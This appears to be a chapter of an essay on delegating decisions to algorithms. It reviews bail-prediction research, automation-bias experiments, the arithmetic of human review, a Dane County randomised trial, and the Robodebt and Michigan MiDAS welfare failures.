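Bail decisions come closer to Meehl's conditions, since a released defendant either comes to court or doesn't. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used machine learning to predict what New York City defendants would do if released, then simulated using those predictions to decide who went to jail. The records covered arrests between November 2008 and November 2013, including 758,027 cases in which a judge had to decide on release.

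New York judges were meant to assess the risk that people would fail to appear in court, an outcome the paper calls "crime" for short. In one simulation, the model jailed as many people as the judges had, but chose different ones, and failures to appear fell by up to 24.7 per cent. Alternatively, the city could have kept failures to appear at the same level and jailed up to 41.9 per cent fewer people. Every category of crime also fell, including violent crime, and the researchers found that the city could have had these gains while also reducing racial disparities.

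This is the strongest evidence for delegation in the courts. Keeping the decision with human judges also harms people. If the second figure is even half right, the city could have released about 200 of every 1,000 people in jail awaiting trial, with no increase in missed hearings.

The estimates are hard to make because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. Computer scientists call this the *selective-labels problem*, and the PSA's developers faced it too. Suppose a judge jails a young man because he threatened a witness in the courtroom, and nobody records the threat. His file looks ordinary, so the model rates him as safe. If researchers then guess his missing outcome from released defendants with similar files, they will count the model's rating as correct, even though he might have harmed the witness if released.

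Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with this partly by comparing judges in New York. A defendant's judge there depends largely on the courtroom and the shift, so judges on the same rota see similar defendants on average, but some release many more than others. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and 18 of them miss court, while a strict judge releases 70 of a comparable 100 and 10 miss court. The researchers can take the lenient judge's 90 and count the 20 with the highest risk scores as jailed. That leaves 70, as many as the strict judge released, and the researchers know whether each of them missed court. If only 6 did, the model did better than the strict judge, and the researchers didn't have to guess what any jailed defendant would have done. This comparison can't cover the 10 people whom even the lenient judge jailed. Any estimate that includes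 them still needs an assumption about how much judges see that isn't in the file.

### Which judges make mistakes

Two judges can treat the same defendant differently because one cares more about liberty, even if both assess his risk correctly. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, re-examined the New York records to separate such differences in values from prediction errors.

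They also used the lenient judges to put bounds on the missing outcomes. In the invented example, 18 of the lenient judge's 100 defendants missed court, and nobody knows whether the 10 who stayed in jail would have. Between 18 and 28 would therefore have missed court if the judge had released everyone. The strict judge had 100 similar defendants, and 10 of those he released missed court, so between 8 and 18 of the 30 he jailed, or at most 60 per cent, would have done the same.

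With such a limit, the researchers could test a judge's choices. A judge may prefer to be lenient with young defendants, so the test compares young defendants only with one another. But if the young people she releases from one risk group miss court more often than those she jails from another could have done even in the worst case, no degree of leniency explains her decisions. The researchers tested the 25 judges with the most cases, who had heard 243,118 between them. At least five of these judges (20 per cent) made systematic mistakes, treating safe and risky defendants too much alike. A statistical rule did at least as well as those five or more judges, across a range of views about how bad a missed hearing is compared with detention.

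The test depends on an assumption about which facts affect a judge's preferences rather than her predictions. The researchers give the example of a defendant's marriage, which the records omit. If family ties made some defendants more likely to miss court and also made detaining them more harmful, a perfectly consistent judge could fail the test. Passing it doesn't prove that a judge predicts well either, because she gets the benefit of the doubt where outcomes are missing.

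### Where the advantage shrinks

A model that researchers build and test on New York's own records may not perform the same as the product a court buys. The proprietary tool COMPAS assessed more than a million offenders between 1998 and 2018, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) found that COMPAS predicted reoffending no more accurately or fairly than people with little or no criminal justice expertise. They also built a simple formula that used two inputs, the defendant's age and number of prior convictions, and performed nearly as well as COMPAS, which uses 137 inputs.

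The two-input formula is itself an algorithm, and a simpler one than Burgess used, though people often cite the study as a defeat for algorithms. The formula's success weakens the case for buying a secret product, since a court could print the formula on a card and a defence lawyer could check it.

The comparison with volunteers has held up less well. *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, published by the US federal courts, argues that the same data show the algorithm to be more accurate than individuals at predicting arrest, and only as accurate as a group of 20 laypeople. Courts could not assemble such a group for every bail hearing. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got nearly identical results under similar conditions, but algorithms beat people in three other datasets. The gap was especially wide when participants,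 unlike those in the original study, were not told after each guess whether it was right. Judges rarely get such prompt feedback, so their working conditions look more like the ones in which people did badly.

All these studies count a forecast as correct if it matches the recorded outcome, but the institution may care about something else. A missed hearing counts the same whether the defendant fled the state or his bus broke down. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that judges may care particularly about violent crime or racial inequity and tested for both, but no dataset contains everything a judge might reasonably consider. The hospital software accurately predicted its recorded outcome, cost, but still directed help to the wrong patients.

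Statistical rules also become less accurate over time, because they rely on the future resembling the cases they were built from. Recht points out that populations often change faster than anyone updates the rules. Technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems for this reason, while medical risk assessments may go unchanged for decades even though they become ineffective within years. Changes in the law reduce accuracy too. New York reformed its bail system in 2019, and Rambachan and Ludwig caution that their findings may not apply to the reformed system. A model fitted to old cases will keep reflecting the old law until someone collects new cases, whereas a judge can read a new statute before it takes effect.

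### Language models on the bench

Bail models forecast an event, but a language model can attempt the legal decision itself. For *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, a simulated appeal in a war-crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The case materials varied in whether they made the defendant sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent.

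GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent and disregarded sympathy, whereas the defendant's good or bad qualities had swayed the human judges, at least at the margins. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports a further experiment, which Posner described in a lecture in April 2026. Human judges and AI models had to work out which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. The judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the models applied the rules consistently and without error.

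The models did better on the second task, but the war-crimes appeal is harder to score because someone must first decide whether sympathy is a bias or part of good judging. Posner noted that law students also apply rules rigidly, and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" His comparison suggests that experienced judges have learned when a rule fits badly, but they may just have become used to indulging their feelings, and we can't tell which from the experiment.

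Models did much worse when they had to write the ruling. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports how several performed on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. They averaged 72 per cent on factual correctness and less than 40 per cent on legal reasoning. Their written decisions named the wrong judicial panels, left out signatures and cited a provision that does not exist. The judges on the marking committee said one model's work would be "disqualified outright" in real conditions.

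The American experiments involved choosing between a few outcomes, the kind of problem on which Meehl expected formulas to do well. The Polish exam also required a complete and properly formed judgment. Developers have since released stronger models, which may write better rulings than the ones tested. But better drafting would not settle the disagreement over sympathy, because GPT-4o's decisions there were legally competent and still differed from the judges'.

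### Caseload, cost, uniformity and blame

Institutions also automate for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. The 25 busiest New York judges each heard an average of nearly 10,000 cases in five years, and a court with that caseload might welcome a tool that was only as good as they were. Simple scoring saves time and money because a computer adds up a defendant's points almost instantly. The savings are less certain for language models whose drafts someone must check, as Nevada's own figures showed. Private arbitration services now promise faster and much cheaper rulings by AI, but these promises are not evidence of the rulings' quality.

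The evidence that the systems decide more uniformly is good, within limits. A fixed formula always gives the same score to the same facts, and the models in Posner's second experiment were more consistent than the judges. But a flawed formula also repeats its mistake every time, whereas a defendant assigned to a careless judge at least had a chance of getting a better one. A uniform score also does not guarantee uniform treatment, since Calaveras and New Orleans would supervise Daniel quite differently even if his score were the same.

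Tools can also protect officials from blame, and this appears to change their decisions. Albright (2024) studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 50 per cent. Albright attributes this to "reputational cover", because judges could point to the recommendation if the defendant was later arrested for a violent crime. This might do some good, since a judge who fears bad publicity may jail people who pose little danger. But a wrong recommendation would protect the judge just as well, so the rise in lenient decisions is not evidence that the tool picked the right people to release.

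## Do human supervisors catch the system's mistakes?

When a court shows a judge a risk score and leaves the decision to her, it expects her to follow the recommendation when it is right and override it when it is wrong. But Albright found that recommendations shield judges from blame, and a judge who feels protected may look less carefully for mistakes. Much of the early research on how people supervise automation came from aviation, where pilots relied on it heavily by the 1990s.

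### Errors in a simulated cockpit

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated system even when other available evidence contradicts it. Someone who acts on a wrong output makes an error of commission, such as stopping a benefit because software wrongly reports a second income. Someone who misses a problem because the system did not flag it makes an error of omission, such as accepting a forged payslip because no alert appeared.

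The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment on both errors in 1999, which Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, also describes. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a simulated aircraft on target while watching a map and a set of gauges. Over eight short flights, 100 events required them to press a button, for example when a gauge entered its red zone. Half the students also had an automated aid that gave alerts and instructions for these events. The aid gave no alert for six events, and for six others it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. The researchers had told these students that the aid could fail and that the other instruments were always accurate, so a student who checked the instruments every time could have avoided all twelve errors.

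Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce (41 per cent), while students without an aid missed 0.18 of the same six (3 per cent). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions (65 per cent). One student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

The students who used the aid failed to check it, even though they thought it less reliable than it was. They guessed that it announced about 81 per cent of events, when it actually announced 94 per cent, so blind faith in the machine doesn't explain their failure very well. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) reports Skitka's view that people take mental short cuts and make less effort when they share a task, even with a computer. It also describes a simulation in which nearly all the pilots shut down an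 engine after a false fire warning. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that such a warning was not enough on its own to diagnose a fire.

The students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for those without it. An airline that counted only total errors would therefore want the aid, even though it made students much worse at responding to the events where it failed, which are the ones human supervisors are there to catch.

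Later experiments try to separate automation bias from ordinary bad judgement by asking for an answer before showing the advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, describes a measure that counts the cases in which someone changes a correct answer to match a wrong output. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used a similar test on an identification task and found automation bias in 9.0 per cent of cases among the general public and 3.9 per cent among cadets at West Point, the US military academy. These rates are far below the students' 65 per cent, but the experiments are not directly comparable. People who have already given an answer have a reason to defend it, and the students in the simulator were busy with a joystick. The West Point study also measured only errors of commission.

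### Advice that fits what people already believe

Reviewers may also follow a system's advice only when it fits their prior beliefs, a pattern called *selective adherence*. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for this in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some were told that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had.

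In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm's advice than the expert's. The second, with 904 people, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person. A neutral score therefore won't necessarily make officials neutral, because they can still choose when to believe it.

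The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found no selective adherence. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, partly because they relied on a discriminatory algorithm. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That may be right, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result. The evidence for selective adherence in these experiments therefore comes from members of the public, and it is uncertain how common it is among officials.

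People sometimes distrust algorithms too much. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) summarises experiments in which people discounted an algorithm's forecasts after seeing it make a mistake, even though it outperformed the human alternative. In other experiments, laypeople gave algorithmic advice more weight than the same advice from a person. When Thea Snow interviewed front-line officials for *From satisficing to artificing*, most said they combined the tool with their own judgement. Fewer ignored it, and very few simply deferred to it. Interviews may understate deference, though, since the pilots who shut down the engine described a more careful procedure than the one they had followed.

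A reviewer can trust a system too much in some cases and too little in others. Suppose the Nevada referee catches a draft ruling that cites the wrong law. She may then lose trust in the tool and start rejecting sound drafts, yet still sign one that omits the hospital's letter. She would override the tool more often without catching more of the mistakes that matter.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 100 of them wrong. A reviewer looks at them all. Let *h* be the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer overrides, and *f* the share of right outputs that the reviewer overrides. Because there are only two possible answers, overriding a wrong output corrects it and overriding a right one spoils it. The number of errors left after review is

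100(1 − *h*) + 900*f*.

A reviewer can add more errors than she removes, even if she rarely overrides a correct output. If a system gets 100 of 1,000 outputs wrong, a reviewer who catches 30 per cent of the wrong outputs and overrides 5 per cent of the right ones corrects 30 decisions and makes 45 correct ones wrong. That leaves 115 errors, 15 more than without review.

| Reviewer | *h* | *f* | Errors left |
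|---|---|---|---|
| Signs everything | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Overrides one case in 20 at random | 0.05 | 0.05 | 140 |
| Catches some errors, spoils some good decisions | 0.30 | 0.05 | 115 |
| Catches as many errors, but spoils fewer good decisions | 0.30 | 0.01 | 79 |
| Catches twice as many errors | 0.60 | 0.05 | 85 |

Review reduces errors only if 100*h* is greater than 900*f*, so the reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one. In other words, more than half of all overrides must be correct, which is the test Meehl wanted for clinicians who depart from a table.

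The more accurate the system, the higher *h*/*f* must be for review to correct more decisions than it spoils. If the system is right 99 per cent of the time, 1,000 outputs include 10 wrong ones and 990 right ones, so the ratio must exceed 99. The reviewer with rates of 0.30 and 0.05 would then correct 3 wrong decisions and make about 50 right ones wrong. If Nevada's tool only just meets its contractual minimum of nine correct drafts in ten, its referees need a ratio above 9, and they need a higher one if the tool is more accurate than that.

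Skitka's figures allow a rough check. Her aid failed on 12 of the 100 events, by silence or by a wrong instruction, and the students who used it responded correctly to 5.64 of those 12. They also got 4.97 of the other 88 events wrong, although the aid was right. Their *h* was therefore about 0.47 and their *f* about 0.056, a ratio of 8.3, when they needed 7.3 to break even. Together with the aid they made 11.3 errors per 100 events, compared with 12 if the aid had acted alone. Some of the 4.97 were probably lapses and not deliberate overrides, but they still count as errors.

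The calculation treats every error as equally bad, which is often wrong. Suppose a welfare office sends only refusals for review, 100 out of 1,000 refusals are mistaken, and wrongly refusing a claim is five times as bad as wrongly paying one. Each correct override then prevents five units of harm and each mistaken one causes one, so review helps if 500*h* exceeds 900*f*, or if *h*/*f* exceeds 1.8. The reviewer who made matters worse under the earlier calculation has a ratio of 6, and would now do much more good than harm. The office would have to accept paying some people who do not qualify.

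Review is harder when there are more than two possible answers, because a referee who correctly rejects a draft ruling may replace it with a different wrong one.

### A trial in Dane County

The best direct test in a court is a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, of the Public Safety Assessment, the points-based tool that scored Daniel. At a first hearing, the judge there chooses between cash bail, which requires the defendant to pay a deposit before release, and a "signature bond", which doesn't. A local grid converted the tool's scores into a recommendation of one or the other. Researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge would see the recommendation.

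Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Tool recommended cash bail | 36% | 35% |
| Judge imposed cash bail | 25% | 26% |
| Judge's decision matched the tool's | 70% | 76% |

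Seeing the recommendation made the judge agree with it slightly more often, but the judge still decided against it in about a quarter of cases. In 162 of those 232 cases, the tool had recommended cash bail and the judge chose a signature bond.

It is hard to tell whether the recommendations improved the decisions, because nobody can see how a defendant given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. This is the selective-labels problem, and the researchers used randomisation to get round it. As an invented example, suppose each group has 100 defendants, and the number who receive signature bonds and then behave well is 60 in the group without recommendations and 62 in the group with them. Because the groups were formed at random, each should contain about the same number of people who would behave well on a signature bond. If two more of them received one in the second group, about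 two fewer must have received cash bail needlessly. The researchers can work out this difference without knowing the total for either group.

The researchers found no significant improvement in the judge's decisions with the tool's recommendation. The overall error rate was about the same with it as without it, whether the outcome was a missed hearing, a new crime or a new violent crime. They also concluded that when the judge overrode the tool, the override was not necessarily correct.

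The tool would probably have done worse than the judge if it had decided alone. Following every recommendation would have led to more needless cash bail, especially for non-white defendants, and to significantly more errors overall when the outcome was violent crime. These results support keeping the judge, but they give a county little reason to buy the tool, because it did not improve the judge's decisions.

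How the judge compares with the tool alone depends on how bad each error is. For missed hearings, the data clearly favoured the judge if needless cash bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed hearing. For violent crime, the ratio had to be at least 0.35. If a wrongful release is four times as bad as needless cash bail, the ratio is 0.25, and the data do not show whether the judge or the tool is better for either outcome. The data did not clearly favour the tool at any ratio between 0.01 and 100.

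These results are compatible with Kleinberg and colleagues' finding that a model could have chosen better than New York's judges. Their model was much more flexible than a short table of points, and they could set its threshold to match the judges' detention rate. The Dane County recommendation also reflected the county's resources and tolerance of risk, so some of its harshness may come from the grid rather than the scores. Ben-Michael and colleagues present their analysis as an illustration of their method on interim data, which is another reason to treat its findings about the tool as provisional.

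A trial like this might also miss changes in the judge's behaviour over time. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) examines trials that randomise individual decisions, as the Dane County trial did. As people get used to a tool, they may defer to it more, tire of its alerts, or learn when to rely on it. The paper models people who increasingly defer to an algorithm that is better than guessing. In that model, the trial underestimates the algorithm's effect, and the underestimate grows as the trial goes on. This is plausible for Dane County, since a judge who sees the recommendation in half the cases has less chance to get used to it than one who sees it in every case.

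### Judges in Virginia and screeners in Pennsylvania

Judges may also disagree with a tool for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Virginia gave its judges risk scores for sentencing, partly to send fewer low-risk offenders to prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac found that defendants with high scores received longer sentences and those with low scores received shorter ones, so judges did respond to the tool. But the researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

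Part of the reason was age. Young defendants tend to get high scores because they reoffend more, but the judges systematically gave them lenient sentences. These overrides look like mistakes when measured by reoffending, but many judges regard a 19-year-old as less blameworthy than a 40-year-old who did the same thing, and sentencing has long treated youth as a reason for mercy. Such a decision might count towards *f*, the share of good outputs that the reviewer spoiled, even though the judge understood the forecast and had a moral reason to depart from it.

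*Man and machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviews the research on criminal justice and concludes that decision aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Judges are therefore unlikely to be deferring to the aids wholesale. But this doesn't show that judges catch the aids' mistakes, since they could be ignoring good and bad recommendations alike.

The most encouraging evidence comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone reports possible abuse or neglect, a call screener uses a risk score to help decide whether to send an investigator. For a time, a technical fault made the software show wrong scores for some families. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova used the fault as a natural experiment. They calculated the correct scores afterwards and examined how screeners had responded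 to the wrong ones.

The screeners changed their decisions after the tool arrived, so they were not simply ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Nobody had told them about the fault, but they had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records themselves, which gave them a way to notice that a score did not fit the case. It helped that the fault affected some of the data behind the score. If the model itself had given too little weight to some kind of danger, the screeners might have had no way to notice.

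### People and AI against the better of the two

Laboratory studies with volunteers have been less encouraging. In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen asked more than 500 online workers to predict how criminal defendants would behave if released before trial. Those who were shown a risk assessment still predicted less accurately than the assessment did on its own, and participants could not reliably judge either its accuracy or their own. Seeing the assessment also pushed people's predictions towards higher risk for Black defendants and lower risk for white ones. The participants were not judges, who may respond differently.

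*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. There were losses in tasks that involved making decisions and gains in tasks that involved creating content.

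The result also depended on who was better at the task alone, with the combination of people and AI tending to do better than either alone when that was the people and worse than the AI alone when it was the AI. This makes sense because a reviewer who is better than the machine can usually recognise a bad output, while one who is worse has to guess which outputs are bad and will wrongly change many good ones. Institutions whose staff predict badly have the strongest case for automating, but they may therefore get the least from asking the same staff to check the results.

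Most of these experiments used systems that produced classifications or scores, whereas a language model gives advice in fluent prose. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues randomly gave some of 50 doctors access to GPT-4 while they worked through difficult cases. The median score was 76 per cent for doctors with access and 74 per cent for those with only their usual resources. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points more than the doctors without it, so giving doctors access to the model did not ensure that they used its better answers.

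A later trial, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (Qazi et al., 2025), tested how wrong advice affected 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed training in the use of AI. Half could consult sound advice from a language model, while the other half got advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases. The second group scored about 14 points lower. The trial was small, but its participants knew more about AI than most reviewers will, and the errors still affected their answers.

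Language models have improved greatly since both trials. A newer model will make fewer mistakes, but as the arithmetic shows, a reviewer will find them harder to catch because each is surrounded by more correct answers. In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested a language model as a replacement for the judge, and it classified defendants less accurately than the judge did. That result may not hold for newer models.

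### Information, feedback and time

The studies disagree largely because their reviewers had different information. The hotline screeners had information that the score lacked, or that contradicted it. Green and Chen's volunteers had only a short description of each defendant, and most of the useful information in it was already available to the assessment. Meehl's results suggest that when a person and a formula have the same facts, the person's departures from the formula will mostly add noise. A judge who hears from the defence lawyer is better placed to catch mistakes, provided that what she hears is relevant to the outcome.

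Reviewers also need to find out when they were wrong, which mattered a good deal in Lin and colleagues' experiment. The feedback judges get is lopsided. If a judge releases a defendant against the system's recommendation and he commits a robbery, she may read about it in the newspaper. But if she jails someone the system recommended releasing, she never learns that he would have come to every hearing. Over the years, this could teach her to fear releasing the wrong people and not notice when she jails people unnecessarily. A benefits officer learns about a wrongful refusal only if the claimant appeals, and many do not.

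Checking also takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using suggestions they were told came from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, and when they had a more favourable view of AI. A system that accepts a recommendation with one click but requires a written justification for every override gives reviewers the same reason to leave errors uncorrected. The extra work could also prevent some bad overrides if it led reviewers to override only when they were sure, so its effect on the total number of errors is hard to predict.

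Having other work to do makes supervision worse. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviewed earlier experiments and found that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention. This was true of experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not prevent it. The student with the joystick had competing tasks, and so does an examiner with a production target. But *Stuck on Suggestions* notes that automation bias has also appeared when people had only one task, perhaps because the output was hard to verify, and that studies disagree about the effect of time pressure. More time should help a reviewer who can check the output against something else, but it is unlikely to help one who has only the output.

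Assigning a person just to watch for errors may not help much either. According to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Sele and Chugunova found that human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations. An office's staff could therefore override the system at a steady rate, but mostly in the wrong cases.

### Whether explanations help

Showing reviewers why a system produced its output may not help them catch its mistakes. *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2021) tested this on three sets of tasks with an AI about as accurate as the participants. Working with the AI improved people's performance, but explanations did not improve it further. Explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct, which lowers both *f* and *h* in the arithmetic of review. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise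 found that explanations had no significant effect on how well people and AI performed together.

Explanations may help people catch a system's mistakes if they make its answers easy to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports five studies with 731 people, using mazes of varying difficulty. Explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers when checking the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze. People seem to weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, so they have little reason to read an explanation that is as hard to follow as the original problem.

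Another approach is to make people think before they see the system's recommendation. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, mentions "cognitive forcing functions", interface features that prompt people to use advice more reflectively. A system might ask the reviewer to decide first, or delay its recommendation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested such features in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) and found that they reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. However, participants liked them less, and they mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

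A useful explanation for the Nevada referee would give the transcript page where the worker mentions her son and the section of the law that the draft applies. The referee could check both in a minute. Two fluent paragraphs about why the refusal is fair would take longer to check and might be more persuasive. Neither kind of explanation would help with the missing hospital letter, because the tool never read the letter and so could not cite it.

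## How does supervision weaken inside an institution?

A referee who checks every citation in her first month with the tool may no longer do so three years later, even if she hasn't become lazy. Suppose she reviews 16 draft rulings a day, spending 30 minutes on each. Her manager notices that she changes very few and sets a target of 48 a day, which leaves her ten minutes for each, enough to read the draft but not the file. Signing takes one click, while an override requires a memo and an investigation, so she overrides only the worst drafts. The manager sees her override rate fall and concludes that the tool rarely makes mistakes. The next year's budget cuts half the referees, and the people who later replace the rest have never written a ruling from scratch. If the tool then breaks down, nobody can clear the backlog without it.

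Supervision can weaken even when everyone acts sensibly on what they can see, because a low override rate looks the same whether the system is good or the reviewers have stopped looking. Suppose one system gets 20 of 1,000 decisions wrong and a careful reviewer catches all 20. Another gets 100 of 1,000 wrong and a hurried reviewer catches only 20. If neither reviewer changes any correct decisions, both offices record 20 overrides, but the second leaves 80 people with wrong decisions.

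Institutions don't always take these steps in order, and some go straight to the last one. Two of the worst failures happened in welfare agencies that removed the human check on the day the system went live.

### Robodebt

Australia pays many benefits fortnightly and reduces them as a person's earnings in that fortnight rise. The Department of Human Services had long compared the earnings people reported with what their employers reported to the tax office. From 2015, a scheme that became known as Robodebt changed how the department handled mismatches. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported on the scheme in 2023. The table draws on the commission's overview, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

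| | Older procedure | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | About 20,000 files a year | 20,000 letters a week from late 2016 |
| First response to a mismatch | An officer checked the file and contacted the person | A letter told the person to explain it online |
| Who had to find the evidence | The officer, who could require details from employers | The recipient, for periods up to about five years earlier |
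| Use of averaged income | Rare, and often with the person's agreement | Automatic unless the department accepted other information |

Averaging divides a person's pay for a period equally among its fortnights. Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims a benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights, correctly reporting that she earns nothing. Her employer's record shows $26,000 for the year, so averaging assigns her an income of $1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she had no work. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above $150 a fortnight (an invented but typical rule), the system calculates that the department overpaid her by $425 in each of the 13 fortnights. She owes nothing, but the system bills her for $5,525, and the department could add a 10 per cent penalty.

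The department had good reason to expect this. Its analysis in 2014 had found that just over 95 per cent of debts calculated by averaging differed from the manually calculated amount, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*. In pilots the next year, about 60 per cent of people did not respond when the department tried to contact them. Many of the letters in the full scheme went to old addresses or to online accounts that people no longer opened. If people did not reply, the system treated the employer's figures as confirmed. Replying could also be risky, because someone who truthfully confirmed that she had earned $26,000 that year gave the system the figure it used for averaging. By late January 2017 the department had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

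The commission found "no meaningful human intervention" in how the online phase calculated and notified debts (quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, 2023). The officers who used to check files still worked there, but they had instructions to direct people to the website, and managers deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters. One officer, Colleen Taylor, raised concerns with her supervisor and directors in early 2016 and wrote to the head of the department in January 2017. The commission found that the head failed to engage with what she said.

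After many complaints, the minister restored a manual step in 2017, so that staff had to act before the system calculated a debt by averaging income. This did little good because the fault was the averaging, which the new step left in place. The law based each payment on what the person actually earned in that fortnight, and government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with it. Clerks applying the same rule by hand would have produced the same false debts. But handling 20,000 cases a week would have required many clerks, and more of them might have protested as Taylor did.

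Outside supervision also failed. Members of an appeals tribunal repeatedly cancelled debts because averaging could not prove them. The department complied in each case but kept averaging everyone else's income, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish those decisions. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigates complaints about federal agencies. Officials misled his office about the legal advice, and he then reported in 2017 that the debts the system raised were accurate given the information available.

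The government stopped raising debts on averaged income alone in November 2019, when it was about to lose in court. It later agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and write off A$1.751 billion in debts. SBS, an Australian public broadcaster, reports that a court approved an A$1.8 billion settlement in 2021, a figure that largely overlaps with those two sums. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. The commission knew of several people who had died by suicide after the department raised alleged debts against them.

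In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct (*NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals*, 2026). One had intentionally misled colleagues in another department who were preparing the proposal for Cabinet, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation. The commission cleared four other people and referred nobody for criminal charges. Michael West Media's *'Grossly disappointing': robodebt victim's despair* (2026) quotes the reaction of Felicity de Somerville, a Melbourne mother. The agency had taken $11,500 from her bank account without warning.

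### Fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's $52 million system, MiDAS, could go beyond the false bills of Australia's Robodebt and issue unemployed workers a finding of fraud. It compared benefit claims with other records, such as employers' reports of wages, and opened a case when they differed. According to the federal appeals court's opinion in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), the system then sent the claimant an online questionnaire and could automatically issue a fraud finding if they didn't answer within ten days. Many of these people had gone back to work and no longer looked at their benefits account. They could have to repay the disputed benefit, plus a penalty of four times that amount.

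Fraud requires intent, which neither a mismatch between two records nor an unanswered message can establish. A human investigator might have phoned the worker and learned that an employer had reported a bonus late. Bridge Michigan, a news organisation that interviewed people accused by the system, reports that the state later acknowledged that no human had double-checked the computer's conclusions. The Michigan failure therefore came mainly from the agency treating an unanswered form as proof of fraud, though poor data made it worse.

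The often-quoted error rate of 93 per cent comes from a review, reported by Associated Press (2017), of cases that the computer had decided. A larger review later that year found that 85 per cent of the 40,195 fraud findings the computer made alone were wrong, as were 44 per cent of another 22,589 in which staff had some involvement (Robert Charette, *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, IEEE Spectrum, 2018).

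Staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so the gap between these rates doesn't measure exactly how much they helped. They probably did help, but the office was still failing with humans involved, because nearly half of the people it accused of fraud had not committed it. When a case reaches an official already marked as fraud, automation bias can lead her to leave it that way.

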